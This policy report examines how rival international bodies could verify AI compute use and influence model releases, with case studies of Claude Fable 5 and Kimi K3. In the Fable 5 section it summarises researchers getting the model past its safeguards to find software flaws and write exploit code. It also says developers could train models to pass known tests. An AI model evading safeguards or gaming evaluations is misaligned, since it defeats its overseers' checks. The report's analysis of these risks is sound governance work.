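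Researchers who want to know whether the new bodies are affecting the UN can start from the figures for 2026. For each measure, they would need to rule out an explanation unrelated to the new bodies.

| Measure | Position in 2026 | Possible sign of weakening | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 163 delegations, more than 60 ministers | WAICO signatories send junior officials | Venue moves to New York |
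| Money | No new regular budget, voluntary contributions | Donors cut UN pledges while funding a newcomer | Cuts to national aid budgets |
| Joint programs | WAICO signatories have centers in the UN network | They withdraw them or leave them idle | The network lacks funds |
| Votes | Resolution 79/325 passed by consensus | WAICO signatories newly vote as a bloc | The Group of 77 already coordinates |

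Attendance figures need care because the published counts for Geneva disagree. The UN reports 163 country delegations, and CADE gives a total of more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Comparing the higher figures with a stricter count in 2027 would suggest a decline that had not happened. The move to New York could instead inflate attendance, since nearly every member state has a permanent mission there and can send someone already in the city. Attendees' rank, and whether they travel from their capitals, would be more informative than the total.

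When the General Assembly adopts an AI resolution by consensus, it does not record which states were for or against it. Researchers would instead have to look at which states sponsored the text, which amendments states proposed and what they said after adopting it. They would also need to compare WAICO's signatories with similar developing countries that did not sign, because the two groups agreed on most of these subjects long before WAICO.

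Pax Silica partners have provided a co-chair for both the 2026 dialogue and the next one, despite Washington's hostility to global governance. None of WAICO's named signatories has provided one so far. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly named the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, a founding member of Pax Silica, as co-chairs of the next dialogue. El Salvador, which provided a co-chair in 2026, had just joined Pax Silica, and its vice-president cited this in Geneva as evidence of his country's commitment to responsible AI governance.

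The most important decision is whether to continue the dialogue after May 2027. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. Chatham House notes that his successor cannot abolish a forum that the General Assembly created but could give it less priority. China and the other WAICO signatories have said that they want the UN at the center, which implies that they would support a renewal and help pay for it. If they let the dialogue lapse while sending ministers to Shanghai every year, that would be the first strong evidence that WAICO was replacing it. The United States could also try to block a renewal, in which case the dialogue might end without either newcomer having caused it.

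## What compute verification requires of an international body

No international body does compute verification yet, so WAICO and Pax Silica have no older institution to displace there, as they could in several other fields. Compute verification means checking whether a state or company uses its AI chips and data centers as it has declared or agreed. Governments that promise to limit or test their most capable models will want evidence that their rivals are keeping the same promise, and few will promise much without it.

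The work has six steps. Each needs technical means and a legal power that states would have to grant.

| Step | Technical means | Readiness | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and data centers | Registers and inventory reports | Ready | A duty to report, with confidentiality |
| Confirm the count | Chip tracking, satellites, power and sales records | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | Access to chipmakers, sellers and undeclared sites |
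| Check large workloads | Security features in chips, network monitors, power sensors | Trials only | A right to install devices and run tests |
| Inspect sites | Visits, cameras, seals | Ready but labor-intensive | Entry at short notice |
| Resolve doubts | Questions, interviews, closer checks | Usable, with uncertain results | Deadlines and a right to demand more |
| Respond to a breach | Sanctions, export controls, withheld licenses | Depends on politics | A decision that the accused state cannot block |

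### Declaring chips and finding undeclared ones

Verification starts with what owners report about themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any organization with thousands of high-end AI chips should declare which clusters it owns and what it runs on them. Companies would guard information about use much more closely than information about ownership, since a rival could copy a training method but would gain little from knowing a cluster's address. There is a precedent for disclosing locations, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

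*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. One counterpart is a confidential inventory of the chips, servers, memory and cooling equipment at each data center, modeled on the lists that nuclear plants file. Filing an inventory requires no new technology, but Krawec rates the idea as hard to carry out because no organization has the authority to demand one.

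States would also have to agree on who must report. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four set a threshold. Those four would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ computing operations, a thousandfold difference. The strictest would also monitor any group of chips as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which would cover many universities and small companies.

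The verifier must then look for undeclared chips. New ones are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. An inspector with access to these companies could follow most new AI chips from the factory to a data center.

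Chips that are already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But when it searched for large data centers, it located only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the world total. Satellite images help with the largest sites. In one test, an image-recognition program found every data center in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four that used less. From above, small data centers look much like other commercial buildings.

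Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state were trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip limit rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the route least likely to expose it, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching misuse at a declared data center but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, a careful violator would build a hidden one. A verification body therefore needs legal access to chipmakers' records and to suspicious undeclared sites, because without it the body would mostly verify the declarations of states that report honestly.

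### Checking what the chips do

Finding a data center reveals little about what its chips are computing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to find out. Three use equipment: security features inside the AI chips, monitors on the cables between them, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

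Developers and governments will resist any check that might expose their secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a procedure meant to keep both sides' information private:

1. A developer trains or runs a model in its own data center. Hardware that both sides have examined produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes what the data was without revealing it.
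2. The developer later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that both sides guard.
3. Computers there check the data against the code. If anyone has altered the data, the two will not match.
4. The verifier's tests run on the data. The developer does not see the tests, and the verifier sees only the result.
5. The neutral data center deletes the data.

The tests have to stay secret because a developer who knew them could train a model just to pass. Some tests are also dangerous in themselves, such as those that probe a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

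Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial in which Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined examined the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organization. They used confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips meant to keep data hidden even while the chip processes it. Harack thinks others could use the approach at scale now for commercial models, but he would not count on it to protect state secrets from a determined attack by the United States or China.

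Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 specialists, are more skeptical of security features built into chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices attached to the chips avoid some of these problems. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install them within several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues warn that precise checks could take one device per chip, or millions in all, and that outside measurements would still leave room for error. Harack and colleagues also conclude that nobody can verify rules on data-center computing today, so the two groups disagree less than their views on these devices suggest. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues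 expected such verification to be possible after five years of serious effort, if governments made that effort.

Even reliable devices would provide no information about unmonitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes this point about small secret data centers, where researchers could develop and use more efficient training methods. It also warns that users might disguise a forbidden workload as a permitted one.

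### Inspections, doubts and breaches

With existing hardware, inspectors can count chips, check monitoring devices for tampering, and compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as usable now, though they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. More demanding audits, in which inspectors arrive at short notice and take sample chips apart, are not yet feasible. States would have to consent to visits in advance, because asking permission for each one would give the host time to prepare.

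Checks will sometimes produce ambiguous results. A data center might use more power than its declared work seems to need, either because its owner is hiding something or because its cooling is inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks. If doubts remain, the verifier could ask the owner to pause the cluster or impose a partial penalty. A treaty would have to set deadlines for each stage, since a state with something to hide would benefit from delay.

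Staff can help resolve such doubts. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a large violation would be hard to keep secret. That advantage will shrink as AI does more of the work of building AI.

If the verifier finds a breach, it must work out whether to blame the customer, the cloud company or the government. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments to report violations on their territory, since a government that reports quickly is probably innocent and one that says nothing may be complicit.

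An international body that verifies compliance usually leaves punishment to others, as the IAEA did with North Korea. In 1992 its inspectors took samples that did not match the country's declaration about plutonium. The agency asked to visit two more sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. Governments did not agree on a response that would stop the program, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors detected the problem.

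### Where chips are and who uses them

The UN panel's figures give a rough measure of how much compute each coalition could inspect. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

Suppose each body could inspect all of these clusters on its members' territory. Pax Silica includes the United States but not China, so it would reach at least 75%, and 85% if its other members had all of the remaining 10%. The same reasoning gives a range for the other bodies.

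| Body | Lowest possible coverage | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 75% | 85% |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 75% | 85% |
| WAICO | 15% | 25% |
| Pax Silica and WAICO together | 90% | 100% |
| UN member states | 90% | 100% |

Pax Silica and WAICO could not both reach their maximum, because they would be dividing the same 10%. If Pax Silica's other members held seven percentage points of that, WAICO's other members could hold only about three. Kazakhstan is the one complication, because it belongs to both.

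Neither coalition covers any of the other side's compute, which is what each side needs to check. The American government wants to know about the 15% of compute in China, where Pax Silica has no member, and China wants to know about the 75% in the United States, where WAICO has no member. Pax Silica's large share of compute does not make it a strong candidate to verify an agreement, because the American government does not need a coalition to learn what is in its own country's data centers.

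Each side can still watch the other from outside. Pax Silica's signatories include the home countries of ASML and all three makers of the specialized memory, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles. Together they could count most of the chips and machines they sell to China. They could not count the chips China makes with its own equipment, and neither sales records nor Pax Pass, the planned cargo-tracking platform, would show what a buyer does with a chip. Satellites and spies add information about large sites, but Harack and colleagues doubt that intelligence agencies could reliably follow all the computing in a rival's data centers.

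The panel's percentages also count clusters by location, though the companies using them may be from another country. If a Chinese developer rented American chips in a Malaysian data center, the panel would count the chips in the rest of the world. WAICO could inspect them if Malaysia allowed it, but the United States would mainly care about who the customer was. Such cases could be common, because American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models (UN News, 2026).

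To deal with this, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing how much compute cloud companies provide to each customer. Auditors would use billing records and activity logs to calculate

compute used = peak speed × utilization × active time × number of chips

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A customer that used 10,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. But if the customer divided the work equally among four cloud companies, each would record fewer than 10²⁵. Auditors would therefore need to combine records from different companies, and probably from different countries. If some of those companies were in Pax Silica countries and others in WAICO countries,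 neither coalition could calculate the total alone.

### How the existing bodies score

The scores below are judgments, as of December 2026, of how close each body is to being able to verify the use of compute. A 0 means the body has nothing suitable, a 1 means it has something to build on, and a 2 means it has enough to begin.

| Requirement | WAICO | Pax Silica | UN bodies | Network of AI safety institutes |
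|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Technical staff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage of both the US and China | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Protection of secrets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trust by inspected states | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust by rival states | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The totals would be misleading because a high score on one requirement cannot make up for a zero on another. For example, an organization with excellent engineers but no right of entry cannot carry out inspections.

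The network of safety institutes comes closest to meeting the technical requirements. Its members include the British institute that took part in the confidential trial, and companies voluntarily give some members access to their models. But the institutes know more about testing models than about counting chips, and China is not a member.

The UN has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Both the United States and China belong to it, but its scientific panel only assesses evidence. The UN has begun to study verification. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief for the UN's Scientific Advisory Board discusses how outsiders could independently confirm how a developer trained a model, what the model can do, and whether its safety tests were done properly. The UN scores 1 for enforcement because the Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States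 and China can each veto them, so the Council can't sanction either of the two states that matter most without that state's consent.

Pax Silica scores 1 for staff and enforcement only because of its members, whose customs and export-control officials know the chip trade and whose governments can refuse to sell chips. WAICO's treaty gives it no power to inspect. It gets its one point because China and its partners would probably accept inspectors from Shanghai more readily than inspectors from Washington.

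### How nuclear inspectors work side by side

If neither coalition would let the other's inspectors in, each might inspect its own members and share the results. Parallel inspectors have a precedent in the nuclear field, where two regional systems operate alongside the IAEA.

The older is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which six countries founded by treaty in 1957. The European Commission keeps accounts of civilian nuclear material in the member states and sends its own inspectors to check them. It can also punish companies directly, in serious cases by withdrawing their nuclear material or putting them under outside management for up to four months.

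The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the IAEA. Euratom's members did not want to give up a system that already worked, but other countries were unwilling to let Europeans vouch for themselves. Under a 1973 agreement, which took effect in 1977, Euratom would continue its inspections and the IAEA would verify Euratom's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations.

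For years the IAEA and Euratom sent inspectors to do much the same work at the same plants. In 1992 they agreed to share equipment and laboratories and to divide tasks, on condition that the IAEA could still reach its own conclusions.

The other regional system grew out of a rivalry between Argentina and Brazil. Both had enriched uranium in secret, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After their military governments fell, they began visiting each other's nuclear sites. In July 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which inspectors from each country check the other's plants.

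In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA. It took effect in 1994, before either country had joined the treaty. The agreement requires the two agencies to work together where they can, avoid unnecessary duplication, reach their own separate conclusions and protect technological secrets.

Brazil tested that last provision in 2004, when it refused to let IAEA inspectors see all of its new centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The two sides agreed to give inspectors enough access to verify the uranium without seeing the full design.

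### Terms for parallel AI inspectors

These cases suggest several conditions under which two AI inspectorates could strengthen each other:

- They use the same definitions and declaration forms. If one counted chips and the other counted computing power, a difference between their figures would prove nothing.
- Each makes some measurements of its own and can report a doubt even if the other is satisfied.
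- They share equipment and divide routine visits, so that data centers do not go through every check twice.
- They agree in advance what inspectors may see, and how an owner can prove compliance without showing the rest.
- Rival states inspect each other through at least one of the two bodies.

WAICO and Pax Silica could meet the first four conditions if their members wanted to, but not the last with their present membership. ABACC reassured Argentina because Argentine inspectors went into Brazilian plants. WAICO's inspectors would all come from countries that chose to join a Chinese-led organization, and Pax Silica's from countries that the United States invited. If each coalition inspected only its own members, Americans would have little reason to believe a clean report on China, and vice versa.

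AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA for the parallel bodies to work beside. Outsiders find Euratom's reports convincing because the IAEA, a global agency, checks them. Without such an agency, two regional systems would produce competing claims. A new global inspector could provide that check, or the two coalitions could exchange inspectors. Either would require an agreement between the United States and China, which the parallel bodies would be set up to do without.

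The comparison is also weak because the nuclear system mainly restrains states that have given up nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which have kept theirs, let the IAEA inspect only the civilian sites they volunteer. They also have most of the world's AI compute, so an AI inspectorate with the same limits would miss most of what it was meant to check. The arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer precedent, since the two countries inspected each other's missile sites directly under a 1987 treaty.

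Nuclear material is also easier to verify than computing. Inspectors can weigh uranium and take samples that show what has happened to it. A chip can switch from training a dangerous model to forecasting the weather without any physical change that an inspector could see. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, whereas a power plant needs about the same amount of uranium each year. An agreement would therefore have to lower its compute threshold over time, which would bring in smaller data centers that are harder to find.

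Hidden sites are a problem for both nuclear and compute verification. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program while the IAEA was regularly checking its declared material. The agency responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. Brazil and Argentina have still not accepted it. An AI treaty could include such access from the beginning, although some governments would then refuse to sign.

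### Proposals for a new verification body

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and adds its own recommendation, a treaty that would require any developer exceeding a compute threshold to submit to audits of its models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. This would build on institutions that already have skilled staff, but the existing network would need a treaty, powers over its own members, and China as a member.

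Some proposals go further and would allow only a single international laboratory to build the most powerful models. Under one proposal, a laboratory called MAGIC would have the sole right to train models using more than 10²⁴ operations. That would simplify verification, since any other training run above that limit would be a violation, but it would also require the United States and China to hand over their leading companies' most valuable work.

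Less ambitious designs leave most of the checking to governments. Harack and colleagues describe one in which an international organization would assess whether each country had put the agreed standards into its own law, much as existing organizations do for aviation and shipping. Foreign inspectors would stay out of data centers, which would make the design easier for governments to accept but give rivals weaker evidence of compliance.

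Krawec suggests that independent researchers could start without any government's permission by building a public database of company announcements, patents, chip shipments and news reports, similar to one that IAEA analysts use. The database could help researchers notice when an official declaration did not fit the public record, though it could not reveal what a data center was computing.

One objection to any new agency is that nobody yet knows exactly what it should verify. An inspector might confirm that a developer ran every required test on a model, but Scholefield and colleagues note that current tests cannot show that a model is safe, as Britain's institute has acknowledged. A treaty might then give governments false confidence. This is a good argument against relying on verification alone, but a weaker one against counting chips or checking the size of training runs, which do not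 depend on those tests.

Another objection is that verification cannot work forever. As chips and algorithms improve, smaller groups will be able to build models that once required a giant data center. Baker and colleagues accept this, and think the aim should be to watch the most advanced systems closely enough to prepare defenses before similar abilities spread. On this view, a verification body would be worth building even if it worked for only a decade or so.

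The agency could itself also become dangerous. Some designs use chips that stop working unless an authority renews their license. This would make the rules much easier to enforce, but it would also let whoever controlled the licenses shut down another country's data centers. Harack and colleagues discuss dividing that control so that several parties must approve each license. If all of them had to agree, though, any one could disable the chips by refusing.

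Verification may not need a new organization. Harack and colleagues take no position, but say that institutions are most valuable when three or more states need to cooperate in complicated ways. The United States and China could start with a bilateral agreement and a neutral data center in a country that both accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that other countries could trust the result because each power would want to catch the other cheating. That works only while the two remain rivals on that issue. If they agreed to overlook each other's violations, other governments would have no inspectors of their own to detect them.

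## How rival bodies bear on the release of AI models

Even a complete record of who uses which chips would not settle whether a developer may release a model trained on them. The United States, the European Union and China can each influence that decision through their own laws, but no international body can stop a release.

### Who can affect a release today

The United States has the most influence because most of the leading developers are American. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing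 it "to other trusted partners". Public release may come much later. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The government had already used a stronger power on 12 June, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and barred every foreign national from using them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent a letter about the controls, but the government did not publish it.

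The likely legal basis is a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Chip companies had received such letters about particular customers in China, but a letter covering all foreigners, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented. In a separate article, Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing scheme that had no basis in statute. Export controls do have a statutory basis, so they gave the government a way to stop a release, which the June order had not done.

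Governments can also delay a release through informal pressure. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI complied. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion by the day of the limited launch. The description fits those weeks, although, oddly, developers could not read the criteria for getting a license.

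CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has no power to stop a release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI reports that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none so that testers can see the most a model could do. But the center depends on the companies' consent and had no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted. By November it also had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

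Developers do not need permission to release a general-purpose model in the EU. Under the AI Act they must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, and must test it and reduce the risks they find. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

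China comes closest to requiring permission. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and file with regulators before they offer the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use. But the measures do not apply to AI that a company keeps from the mainland public, so they are poorly suited to controlling what foreigners download. In July 2026 the authorities also began building a safety benchmark for models (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

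| Government | Before release | After release | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary access, informal requests | Export controls | American models, for foreign users anywhere |
| EU | Duties to notify and test | Restriction, recall, fines | Models offered in the EU |
| China | Security assessment and filing | Orders to correct or suspend a service | Services to the mainland public |

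### Five tests for an international body

An international body that wanted to influence releases would need some of the same powers. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. **Pre-release access.** Can it use a model before the public does, preferably with the safeguards off?
2. **Ability to evaluate.** Does it have the staff, computers and unpublished test questions to find dangerous abilities?
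3. **Power to delay.** Can it make a developer wait while it resolves a concern?
4. **Sharing of results.** Do governments without testers of their own learn what it found?
5. **Remedy after release.** Can it get a dangerous model changed, restricted or withdrawn?

| Test | WAICO | Network of safety institutes | UN bodies | CAICT's initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release access | No | Some members, by agreement | No | No sign of it |
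| Ability to evaluate | Not yet | Strong in a few members | Assesses evidence | Some, through CAICT |
| Power to delay | No | No | No | No |
| Sharing of results | Possible | Methods more than results | Yes, for published evidence | Pools methods and resources |
| Remedy after release | No | No | No | No |

The network scores best, but mostly because of what individual members can do. It took its current name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Microsoft has separate testing agreements with the American and British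 institutes, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, but Kenya's membership in the network does not entitle it to see the same models.

The network's members have tested models together since 2024, when several of them examined Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta had already published that model's weights, so the exercise compared methods and could not inform a decision about release. In July 2026 the network completed its first common guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), on automated evaluations, which score a model's answers by a repeatable method, often with another language model as the marker. Members also agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems, including the tools a model can use, but UK AISI acknowledged after the San Diego meeting that members had not settled how to do this.

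In July the Chinese research institute CAICT invited others to pool evaluation methods under its International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. CAICT has some influence over Chinese developers through a set of voluntary commitments it leads, under which companies set up safety teams, define their own risk limits and take security measures when they publish a model openly. That relationship could eventually give CAICT early access to Chinese models. There is no public record so far of a joint international test under the initiative.

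WAICO has no testers. According to Fudan University, China's action plan of July 2026 proposes open platforms for sharing good practice on AI safety. Financial Express reports that the statement from that month's Shanghai conference supported guardrails for frontier models. WAICO could adopt either idea, but neither would give it access to a model. The UN's scientific panel shares its findings with every country, which helps governments that have no testers, but it does not examine models before release.

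### A closed model: Claude Fable 5

The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows how little part international bodies play when a government acts. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

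Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report and issued its order on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, foreign users lost a useful product with almost no effect on what attackers could do. But this is Anthropic's own account, and the government has not published its reasons.

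Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos returned only to a set of approved American organizations, while Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign partners.

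No international body had a role at any stage. The company, another American company and several American agencies handled access, evaluation, delay and remedy among themselves. The United States belongs to the network of safety institutes, but its membership did not protect users in the other member countries. A remedy was possible because the model ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off or update.

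The episode gave other governments a reason to want a say. Many Pax Silica signatories are seeking reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, according to participants in a July forum summarized by Tanner and colleagues. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks such abrupt changes could make China look like the steadier partner. WAICO could gain members as a result, even if it never tests a model.

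### An open-weight model: Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day of the WAICO signing. At first people could use it only as an online service, and the company planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model between those dates, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

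The institutes found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average. The strongest American models reached 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at such tasks in June, reached 11.

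More worryingly, K3 completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network had no defenders and had been deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, poorly protected systems once someone had given it access.

K3's launch gave the testers useful time before the weights were published, but not the kind of pre-release access CAISI gets from American companies. They had to work around Moonshot's hosting of the model, which limited the tests they could run. If the results had been much worse, the two institutes could have warned people, but only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have delayed the release of the weights. WAICO had existed for a week as a signed text, and there is no sign that CAICT or any UN body tested the model before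 publication.

Users could download K3 by 13 August, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Anyone who runs a copy on their own computers can get around its safeguards, a problem CAISI identified for open-weight models in general when it assessed GLM-5.2. A classifier like the one that allowed Fable's return would protect only the copies whose operators chose to install it.

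Governments still have some influence over K3 because of its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and NVIDIA's listing for developers describes a format that uses about four bits for each. In that format, the weights alone take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 NVIDIA H100 chips. Most people will therefore use K3 through a hosting company, and a government can require companies on its territory to add filters or stop offering the model. That would deter casual misuse, but a well-funded criminal group could rent the chips.

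### Why the most permissive country sets the standard for open weights

A government can restrict a closed model in its own market even if other countries allow it, but once a developer publishes open weights anywhere, people everywhere can get them. Suppose three countries rate models from 1 to 10 by their most dangerous ability, and each developer publishes the strongest model it can build that its government allows.

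| Country (invented) | Most its rules allow | Most its developers can build | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 6 |

People in all three countries can download a model at level 6. If each country *i* has a legal limit *L* and a technical limit *T*, the level available everywhere is

max over *i* of min(*L*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ)

Country A could tighten its limit from 3 to 1 without changing the level available worldwide. If country C's developers improved to level 8, everyone would have level 8. If C lowered its legal limit to 4, the worldwide level would fall only to 5, because country B's developers would still publish level 5 models. An agreement therefore has to include every country that can build a dangerous model and would let its developers publish it.

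At the frontier, that group is mainly the United States and China. An agreement between them would do more to control dangerous open weights than one among all of WAICO's signatories except China. WAICO could matter if its members persuaded China to set a limit, but they mostly joined for better access to AI and have little reason to ask for one.

The example exaggerates in one respect, since some developers keep their best models closed even when the law lets them publish. It also ignores the benefit of delay. If C's developers need a year to reach level 8, strict rules in A and B give defenders a year to repair software and prepare. K3's results suggest that the leading open-weight model was still well behind the best closed models at hacking in July 2026, so controls on the closed models had some value. Such controls have less value for abilities that open models already have, as Anthropic's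 tests of Kimi K2.7 illustrate.

### Access, security and commercial strategy

Chinese officials present open models as a form of development aid. "Open source is good for all countries", CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, said in Geneva in July, according to Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026). Participants in the forum summarized by Tanner and colleagues suggested that China has helped other countries build capacity more through open models than through diplomatic commitments. A ministry that downloads a model can adapt it to a local language and keep sensitive records on its own machines. A foreign government also cannot cut off the ministry's access, as the United States did to Fable's users.

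The poorest countries benefit less from open weights. A government without 18 advanced chips cannot run K3 itself, so it would have to rent the model from a hosting company and could still lose access. Smaller open models are easier to run but less capable. Training and shared computing power, which WAICO and the UN both say they want to provide, would make open weights much more useful to these countries.

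The security objection is that a government that cannot withdraw copies of a model from a health ministry cannot withdraw them from a criminal either. The evidence on Chinese models' safeguards is mixed. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models that CAISI used for comparison, but resisted some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than Western ones. But even good resistance to jailbreaks would not help much once users run the weights themselves, because they can remove the safeguards, so what matters most for open models is what they can do without them.

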